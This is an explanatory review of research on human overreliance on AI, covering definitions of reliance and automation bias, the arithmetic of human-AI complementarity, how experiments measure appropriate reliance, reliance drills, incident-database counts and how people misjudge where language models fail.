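# Matching human and AI capabilities to predict and prevent overreliance on AI

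## What overreliance is and where it can do harm

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means following an AI system when it is wrong, or handing it work that it cannot do well. Psychologists and engineers first studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms, decades before chatbots, and much of their vocabulary is still in use. Among recent cases, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up, and developers who put AI-written code into use without finding its security holes. They also sorted the 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share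 of all incidents did not fall or clearly surge. Because these figures count reported failures, they are weak evidence of how often overreliance happens per use.

The harm from a wrong AI answer depends on what the person could have done alone. When an AI misses a fracture, relying on it makes the diagnosis worse only if the doctor would otherwise have spotted the fracture. Researchers therefore compare the person with the AI, by type of ability or case by case, to predict where overreliance could do harm.

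### Reliance, trust and their failures

Relying on an AI system means following its advice or using its output. A driver who turns left because the navigation app shows a left turn is relying on the app. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver who trusts the app may still take a familiar road because typing in the address is a bother, and a driver who distrusts it may follow it anyway in an unfamiliar city. Lee and See also describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

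Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, define overreliance as users accepting incorrect AI outputs. For example, a traveller might arrive at a closed museum because a chatbot gave the wrong opening hours. Ibrahim and colleagues also include unwise delegation, such as letting a chatbot choose a present for a friend when it has no information about them. Underreliance is the opposite failure of rejecting or ignoring the AI when it is right, as when a driver dismisses a correct traffic warning and gets stuck in the jam. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that this requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

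Automation bias is a narrower term than overreliance, and its definition includes a cause. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This can lead to errors of omission, such as when a writer stops proofreading and misses "form" typed for "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. It can also lead to errors of commission, such as when a writer accepts the checker's wrong "correction" of a surname.

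The stakes are higher in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give alerts, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group working without software. This last result matters most here because it compares people who had assistance with similar people who had none.

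### Who is right on which case

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone marks both sets of answers. Each question falls into one of four groups. The numbers below are invented and show the same person paired with two different AIs.

| | With the first AI | With the second AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 70 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 0 |
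| Only the AI right | 20 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Person's score alone | 70 | 70 |
| AI's score alone | 80 | 80 |
| Best possible combination | 90 | 80 |

The best possible combination is the score the person and AI would reach if, on each question, they followed whichever of them was right. With the first AI that score is 90, because both get the other 10 questions wrong. Complementarity means that person and AI together do better than either does alone, which here requires a joint score above 80. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the same condition in terms of error, requiring the team's error to be lower than either individual error.

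If the person follows either AI blindly, their score rises from 70 to 80 and they accept 20 wrong answers. A simple count of overreliance is therefore the same for both AIs. But with the first AI, 10 of those 20 acceptances replace a right answer with a wrong one. With the second AI none do, because the person would have been wrong on all 20, so blind following already achieves the best possible combined score.

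Two accuracy figures cannot distinguish these situations, because the harm from overreliance depends on how much the person's and the AI's errors overlap. If the person gets *h* questions right, the AI gets *a* right, and *b* of these are questions both get right, then only the person is right on *h* − *b* questions, and the best possible combination of their answers gets *h* + *a* − *b* right. With scores of 70 and 80 out of 100, *b* can be anywhere from 50 to 70. Always following the AI loses 20 answers the person had right if *b* is 50 and none if *b* is 70, while the best possible score falls from 100 to 80. If the errors were independent, *b* would be 56 and the loss would be 14 answers.

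Reaching 90 is difficult because nobody tells the person which questions the first AI gets wrong. Suppose the person keeps every answer on which the two agree and, where they disagree, overrules the AI rightly *r* times and wrongly *w* times. The joint score is then 80 + *r* − *w*, which is higher than the AI's own score only if *r* is greater than *w*. With the second AI, *r* is always zero, so every such overruling lowers the score by a point.

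Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version. Provided that shared answers stand, complementarity arises exactly when people are more often right than wrong in overruling the AI, and also more often right than wrong in switching to its answer. They then examine seven sets of clinical data in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and decided again. Two of the seven make a real counterpart to the invented example:

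- Radiologists reading knee MRI scans were right 76% of the time alone, against 80% for the AI. Only the radiologist was right in 14% of judgements, which puts the best possible combination at 95%.
- Clinicians looking for inflammatory lesions in the small bowel were right 78% of the time, against 81% for the AI. Only the clinician was right in 9% of judgements, and the best possible combination was 90%.

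On accuracy the two settings are nearly the same, yet the radiologists had noticeably more to lose by deferring.

The radiologists mostly did not defer to the AI, and they finished at 77%, below the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues attribute such failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts for the MRI data do not fit that explanation well. Radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times, but 238 times they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Most of the avoidable loss was therefore due to underreliance. The AI was simulated, and the radiologists had committed themselves to an answer before seeing its output, which may have made them stubborn. The harm overreliance does depends on people's behaviour as well as on the overlap of errors, which determines how much harm is possible.

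Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed rule for settling disagreements between a human and an AI, such as following whichever is more confident, is safe in general. They assume that both parties are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which one of them gives a 70% chance, 70% turn out positive. Even so, any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one answer will in some settings do worse than the worse of the two parties, unless it practically always sides with the same one. This is because calibration holds over all of a party's cases together, so a confidence of 95% may be far too high among the cases where the other party disagrees. Only complete certainty avoids this problem, so one workable arrangement is for one party to decide and the other to step in only on obvious mistakes. Any more ambitious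 arrangement needs data on how the two parties' errors are related.

Such data vary a good deal by task. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 pictures blurred with noise. They estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a program's, compared with about 0.7 between two people's, so there was much to gain from combining a person's judgements with a program's. Forecasting looks less promising. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on one set of real-world questions, though only 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the models' errors less like people's, such as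 asking for contrarian reasoning, but the correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. The two papers measure correlation differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to justify measuring the overlap for each task and each AI.

The best possible combination is a limited yardstick because it can be calculated only once the correct answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues also point out that a team can achieve complementarity and still perform badly, if each member alone performs worse. A team can even do better than the best possible combination, because seeing the AI's answer can prompt a person to think again. In another of the clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues examined, endoscopists judging colorectal lesions reached the right diagnosis in 245 of the 1,371 judgements where they and the AI had both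 started out wrong. In 173 other judgements, both started out right but the endoscopists then abandoned the correct diagnosis.

### Where the comparison came from

The practice of comparing people with machines, ability by ability, goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's best-known page, a list of 11 statements. People appeared better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, among other things, while machines appeared better at fast responses, routine work, deduction and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever side does it better. But the report also acknowledged that nobody could foresee what machines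 might one day do, and urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation changes the operator's job from doing the work to watching the machine do it and stepping in when something goes wrong. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and the skills they need for taking over fade with disuse. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the operator also has no good basis for deciding which of them to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A milder version of the problem occurs in driving. According to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications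 of the ACM, drivers using adaptive cruise control can take longer to respond to hazards. When human and AI abilities are compared, a person's score when working alone may therefore overstate what the same person will catch as a monitor.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures, using terms that engineers still use. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglect of it, often after too many false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how that affects human performance.

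Lee and See tied misuse and disuse to trust that does not match what a machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that trust should match a machine's overall capability, but also rise and fall with real differences in capability and be specific to particular functions of the machine. The finer matching matters in the invented example, where both AIs score 80 and so deserve the same overall trust, but knowing *which* answers to doubt helps only with the first.

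### Rival explanations

Researchers disagree about why people follow an AI where it is wrong, and each explanation leads to a different remedy. Some think people misjudge the AI's ability, and *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) notes that users struggle to form an accurate picture of how an AI system behaves. Others think people accept the output at face value without much thought, and *Black Box Warning* describes doctors as doing what takes the least mental effort when they receive automated advice. A third group thinks people do consider whether to check the output, but skip the check when it would take more time and effort than it seems worth. Ibrahim and colleagues point to misleading answers, because language models present fabrications in the same fluent, confident wording as facts. Some researchers also suspect that the work is wrongly divided between people and AI. *Three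 Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* observes that if the AI is simply more accurate, it is unclear why a person should be part of the decision at all.

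## How experiments measure overreliance

To measure overreliance on an AI system, researchers usually give people a task with known answers, show them the AI's advice and record their decisions. Some of the advice has to be wrong, because people can't overrely on an AI that is always right. Experiments differ in whether participants answer before seeing the advice, which determines what the results can show.

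### When the advice appears

In a sequential experiment, participants answer, then see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. Psychologists had long used this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant read 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. They gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it, then saw the AI's verdict and could revise their own verdict and confidence rating.

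In a concurrent experiment, participants see the AI's advice from the start. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), 121 people decided on 12 loan applications, each with an AI recommendation to lend or not. Participants learned that the AI could be mistaken from three practice rounds, one of which had a wrong recommendation.

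Only a sequential experiment records each participant's answer before they see the AI's. When someone in the loan experiment follows a wrong recommendation, researchers can't tell whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistake anyway. In a concurrent experiment, researchers can estimate only the AI's average effect, by adding a control group that works without the AI.

However, asking for an answer first may change how people behave. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may cling to their first guess, and that in many real settings nobody decides independently before seeing the AI's output. Asking for the user's own answer first is also a known remedy for overreliance, a form of what designers call cognitive forcing. A sequential experiment may therefore find less overreliance than the same people would show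 at work.

A good AI also makes too few mistakes for a short experiment to measure overreliance. The AI in the hotel study was 86% accurate, so it would have made about two errors on a random set of 16 reviews. Schemmer and colleagues instead chose eight reviews that the AI got right and eight that it got wrong. Jakubik and colleagues, whose model was 85% accurate, similarly chose eight loans that it got right and four that it got wrong.

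Planting errors in this way gives researchers enough cases to compare groups of participants, but it cannot show how often people overrely in ordinary use. It also makes always following the AI a worse strategy. Someone who did so with the hotel AI would be right 86% of the time on ordinary reviews and 50% of the time in the experiment.

### From agreement to relative reliance

The measures below all count what people do. Questionnaires are a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI, and so accounted for only about 18% of the variation.

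The invented example from the previous section shows how the measures differ. The person and the first AI are both right on 60 of the 100 questions and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the person is right on 10. Suppose the person sees the AI's answers and may revise their own. They keep every answer on which the two agree. They switch to the AI's answer on 15 of the 20 questions where only the AI is right. Where only they are right, they keep their answer on 4 of the 10 questions and switch to the AI's wrong answer on the other 6.

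The **agreement rate** is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, here 91 out of 100. It can be calculated under either protocol, but it includes the 70 questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. It is also a poor measure of accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who agree with it 70% of the time. Depending on which advice those people reject, their accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If they cannot tell right advice from wrong, they will average 58%, and their expected accuracy could not exceed the AI's at any agreement rate.

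The **switching rate** covers only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the number of times people switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. In the example, that is 21 out of 30, or 0.70.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the **weight on advice**, which is the distance a person moved towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

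weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a town is 40 km away, sees the AI's estimate of 60 km and settles on 55 km, the weight given to the advice is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. If the town is really 70 km away, the AI's estimate is wrong but has still improved the person's answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) therefore counts a switch to a less wrong estimate as good reliance. For its multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, where one wrong answer is as bad as another, it counts any switch to wrong advice as overreliance.

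Agreement, switching and weight on advice don't depend on whether the AI was right. The simplest measure that does is the **acceptance of wrong advice**, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people end up giving. Jakubik and colleagues measure overreliance this way. In the example, the AI is wrong on 20 questions and the person ends up with its answer on 16 of them, which gives 0.80. But on 10 of those 16, the person had made the same mistake unaided.

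Schemmer and colleagues object to mixing these cases. They argue that, ethically, it matters a great deal whether an AI talked someone out of a right answer or the person could not have solved the problem anyway. They therefore count only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and they report two numbers:

**relative AI reliance** = wrong first answers that people gave up for the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

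**relative self-reliance** = right first answers that people kept against the AI's wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

| Measure | Calculation in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | (70 + 15 + 6) ÷ 100 | 0.91 |
| Switching rate | (15 + 6) ÷ 30 | 0.70 |
| Acceptance of wrong advice | (10 + 6) ÷ 20 | 0.80 |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 ÷ 20 | 0.75 |
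| Relative self-reliance | 4 ÷ 10 | 0.40 |
| Final accuracy | (60 + 15 + 4) ÷ 100 | 0.79 |

The person has improved from 70 to 79 but is still a point below the AI alone. As long as shared answers stand, the final score follows from the two relative measures:

final score = both right + relative AI reliance × only AI right + relative self-reliance × only person right

If relative AI reliance is 0.75, the person fails to adopt 5 of the AI's right answers. To score higher than the AI, they would have to keep their own answer on at least 6 of the 10 questions where only they are right.

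Studies can correctly report different overreliance rates for the same person if they use different denominators. The 6 right answers that the person gave up are 60% of the cases where only the person was right. The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* defines overreliance as a share of all disagreements, which makes the same 6 answers 20%. Counting all wrong advice accepted gives 80%.

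Both relative measures are necessary because either one alone is easy to maximise. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer gets a perfect score for AI reliance and zero for self-reliance, and someone who never switches gets the reverse. Real interventions can also move the two scores in opposite directions, though less extremely. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The ranges of uncertainty were wide, but the pattern looks more like greater willingness to follow the AI than better judgement about when to follow it.

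A single overall score can hide such a shift. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

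Bo, Wan and Anderson combine the two measures into a ratio, dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. The person in the example scores 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 1.25. A ratio of 1 would mean switching to right and wrong advice at the same rate. The ratio is a useful sign of how well someone tells right advice from wrong, but a bad guide to performance. Someone who switched on 2 of the 20 questions where the advice was right, and on none of the 10 where it was wrong, would have an infinite ratio but a final score of only 72.

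The relative measures are also calculated from few cases. In the hotel study, people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation were right 55.5% of the time before the advice. The AI was wrong on eight of the 16 reviews, so each participant's relative self-reliance depended on the roughly four of those eight that the participant had first judged correctly. The group averages, 0.30 for AI reliance and 0.72 for self-reliance, are much more dependable than any individual's score. Relative self-reliance can't be calculated for the second AI from the previous section, because that AI is right whenever the person is.

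### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

If a doctor knows that an AI is right on 95% of scans of a certain kind, and that doctors reading such scans alone are right on 70%, it is sensible for the doctor to follow the AI on one of these scans. But if the AI is wrong on that scan, the measures that depend on correctness will still count the decision as overreliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reject such measures for this kind of reason. They build on Fok and Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. They also point out that outcome measures can lead to contradictory diagnoses, as in the running example. The person's score of 79 against the AI's 80 suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. Yet the person fell 11 points short of the best possible score of 90, losing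 6 by following the AI and 5 by rejecting it.

Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how often each side is right in cases of that kind, and chooses between the two answers accordingly. To apply it to the example, suppose the 30 disagreements are of two kinds that a careful person could tell apart. On 18 familiar questions, the AI is right 16 times and the person twice. On 12 unusual questions, the AI is right 4 times and the person 8 times. The calculation then has five steps:

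1. The *rational baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 80.
2. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. They follow the AI on the familiar questions and the person on the unusual ones, which gives 60 + 16 + 8, or 84. This is less than 90 because even they cannot know which familiar questions the AI will get wrong.
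3. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI. The ideal decision-maker does so 18 times out of 30 and the person 21 times, so the person overrelies slightly.
4. The *reliance loss* is the cost of following the AI too much or too little. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 21 times would add 3 unusual questions to the 18 familiar ones and would score 83 on average. The loss is therefore 1 point.
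5. The *discrimination loss* is what remains. The person followed the AI 21 times as well, but on the wrong questions, and scored 79 instead of 83. Poor discernment cost them 4 points.

Guo and colleagues then divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is 4 points here, to get 0.25 and 1.00. These figures suggest that a general warning to trust the AI less would leave most of the problem unsolved, and that the person mainly needs help recognising the unusual questions.

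The example also shows that outcome measures can mislead. The ideal decision-maker would score only 0.80 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Two of their decisions would count as overreliance, even though they made the best available choice every time.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of complementarity. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations did not help because of overreliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly,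 and nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, compared the two protocols directly. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without making people better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

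The framework has its own weaknesses. When every case is a unique text, it is hard for researchers to know how often the AI is right on similar cases. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the experimental data as if they were the full truth. That gives the ideal decision-maker something close to hindsight and can exaggerate the discrimination loss, which is the loss from poor discernment, although a check that grouped similar cases led to the same conclusions. The framework also allows only a choice between two answers, so it does not fit estimates that people can average. Finally, researchers cannot tell from the discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

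There are also good reasons to use outcome measures. They require no assumptions about what a participant could have known. If researchers assign people to groups at random and give them the same cases, bad luck affects all groups alike, so a difference in relative self-reliance is still meaningful. Schemmer and colleagues also accept that nobody can detect purely random errors, and they treat perfect scores as a theoretical limit. They are interested in errors with a pattern that an attentive person could notice. Outcome measures are therefore adequate for comparing two versions of an interface, but not for blaming a particular user for a particular decision or finding out what kind of help people need.

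### Three definitions in use

The field has not settled on one approach. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis searched two databases and found 22 experimental studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision with the truth. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two used the dominance view, which asks whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or detrimental. The three views give different names to the same events:

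| What happened | Questions in the example | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong, answer stays | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Person right, AI wrong, person switches | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Person right, AI wrong, person holds firm | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
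| Person wrong, AI right, person switches | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Person wrong, AI right, person holds firm | 5 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |

"Beneficial overreliance" would be a contradiction under the other two views. Anyone comparing percentages from different studies has to check which view each study uses. The same is true of the review's tally of interventions, in which seven studies found a benefit, five found harm and six found no clear effect.

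Twenty of the 22 experiments used a sequential protocol, in which participants answer before they see the AI's advice. Four used a concurrent protocol, some of them in addition to the sequential one. Twenty recruited novices, mostly crowd workers from online platforms, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Most of what researchers know about overreliance therefore comes from laypeople who had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice. Doctors and programmers who start from an AI's draft may behave differently.

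### What chatbots change

All these measures assume that the AI gives one answer, which is either right or wrong, and that the person then accepts or rejects it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why conversations with chatbots rarely fit these assumptions. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, such as a sound argument built on a false figure. It may make the case for two options without choosing one. A user may also accept a chatbot's reasoning but reject its conclusion. Questions about a career or a relationship may have no correct answer.

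Chatbot users also decide when to ask for advice. Laboratory participants all see advice on every case, but a chatbot user may ask only about the questions they find hard, and may rephrase a question until they like the reply. There is often no record of the user's own answer before they saw the advice, and an early suggestion can shape everything they write afterwards.

Some experimenters get around this by planting errors in open-ended work. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could open a window with 20 AI suggestions. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread, and the study measured overreliance by how many of these a participant copied. But participants were promised 10 cents for each valid use, with no deduction for invalid ones, and a further $2 if all 20 of their uses were plausible. Someone who had given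 up on the $2 had nothing to lose by copying every suggestion, so some of the copying may have been a sensible gamble rather than overreliance.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses a task closer to office work. Participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. The study counted accepting a faulty draft as overreliance and finding fault with a sound one as underreliance. Participants generally judged the faulty projects less accurately than the sound ones. But they never wrote their own drafts, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have made the same errors without the AI.

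Ibrahim and colleagues also propose measuring edit distance (the number of changes it takes to turn the user's own draft into the final version), how much of the AI's output a user adopts from one turn to the next, and whether the user opens the sources. A large edit distance shows heavy reliance if the changes came from the AI, but the reliance is excessive only if those changes were bad. For tasks without a correct answer, they suggest counting it as overreliance when people rely on the chatbot and do not achieve what they wanted. The objection of Guo and colleagues applies to this definition, because plans can fail through bad luck. The definition also doesn't account for whether the person would have done better alone.

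*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues for observing how users interact with the AI rather than counting bad outcomes, because the count cannot separate considered reliance from blind compliance. For example, two users may accept a false claim, one after comparing it with a source that repeats the mistake and the other without reading it properly. Researchers can distinguish them only by recording what each user did before accepting the claim.

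Delegation is even harder to measure, since a person who delegates a task may never see any advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people which AI advisors they would consult on everyday tasks and, separately, which they would allow to act for them, such as by sending an apology or choosing which job candidates to move forward. Participants did not see what the advisors would have said. Their answers show whether they were willing to delegate, but not whether delegating would have turned out badly.

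### Drills and incident reports

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for employers to test whether their staff overrely on the AI system they use every day. The employer secretly puts mistakes into the system's output. The idea comes from the fake scam emails that many companies send to their employees to see who clicks on them.

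In one example from Hunter and colleagues, a drill tests doctors who use an AI to draft emails to patients. The organisers first choose a kind of mistake to plant that is small but medically important. They then assess the risks and set up the email system so that no message containing the mistake can reach a patient. During the drill, perhaps one draft in a thousand contains the mistake, and a doctor who tries to send it gets a warning. Afterwards, the organisers look for side effects and offer training if many doctors failed. In some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

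A drill tests people during their real work, which few experiments do, but it is a crude test of any individual. If one draft in a thousand contains a planted mistake, a doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would meet one about once a month, and a single miss may be an ordinary lapse. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Counting a miss as overreliance therefore assumes, without testing, that the doctor would have got the email right alone. A doctor who distrusted every draft would also pass the drill. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could push people into underreliance, make them anxious or drive them to AI tools that nobody monitors. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students to test whether drills work, but they did not run it.

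Incident reports can show overreliance outside tests. For the count mentioned in the previous section, Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models the title and description of each report in the AI Incident Database. They counted the 147 reports (11%) that all three models labelled as overreliance. One of the researchers then labelled 100 reports by hand without seeing the models' labels. The two sets of labels matched in 78 cases, giving a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

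That only weakly supports the figure of 147. The paper describes the 100 reports as half positive and half negative by the models' labels, but its results table gives 37% positive. If the table is right, the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 reports the models had labelled negative. At that rate, the models would have missed about 200 cases in the whole database, more than they found. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends. The labels also cover any harmful failure to check an AI's output, whether or not the person could have done better alone.

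## The view that people misjudge where the AI is able

One explanation of overreliance is that people misjudge what the AI can do. They see it succeed at a few tasks and infer what else it can handle, using rules that work well for other people. Anyone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly do long division, so a user who sees a chatbot solve the calculus problem will trust it with the division. But an AI system may fail at tasks that people find much easier than the ones it does well. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which participants saw how an agent did on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was a person and poorly when it was a language model.

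On this view, people who overrely may be paying full attention and acting sensibly on false beliefs about what the AI can do. Telling them to think harder would therefore do little good. The remedy is to show them where the AI fails, or to build AI systems whose failures are easier to predict.

### Mental models of an AI's errors

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied the "error boundary", the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Users form a mental model of this boundary, which may be inaccurate. For example, a doctor might know that an AI makes mistakes about older patients with high blood pressure, and overrule it only for them. Of two equally accurate AIs, the one whose errors the doctor can describe is more useful.

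To test this, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which they checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin gave a recommendation on each object, and the workers could accept it or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned them 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost them 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The game set the rule for defects at random, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They saw the result after every choice.

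When Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, workers gradually learned it. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about small circles and right about everything else. The worker first learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the errors followed a two-part rule, such as red squares and small circles, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so these results may overstate how fast ordinary users learn.

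### What people infer from one answer

A chatbot's errors can't be summed up as simply as "small circles", and its users can try only a tiny part of what it might do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) therefore studies how people extrapolate. It defines a human generalisation function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after the person has seen its answer to another.

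Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples through an online survey. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections for language models, and ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for instance, has no bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and increasingly chose pairs that seemed likely to change respondents' estimates.

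They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would revise their estimate. On 492 new pairs, it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple formula that used only whether the first question was answered correctly scored 0.60. People's inferences are therefore fairly regular, so developers could in principle predict them. People were also more likely to revise their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one.

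A more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. The user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic and gives it only those questions, so all 100 answers are right. The second model seems good at mathematics in general, so the user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only 67%, although it can answer every question the first model can. The user is worse off with the second model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, because the 100 extra right answers then don't make up for the 100 wrong ones.

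To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the beliefs that BERT predicted. If *b* is the predicted belief that the model will get a question right, the score for that question is:

- *b*, if the model gets it right
- α × (1 − *b*), if the model gets it wrong

They add up these scores and divide the sum by the highest total possible. The weight α sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. A weight of 1 corresponds to a user who gives the model any question it seems more than 50% likely to get right, and a weight of 99 to a user who requires 99%. GPT-4 came first with 0.569 at a weight of 1, but last with 0.379 at a weight of 99, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

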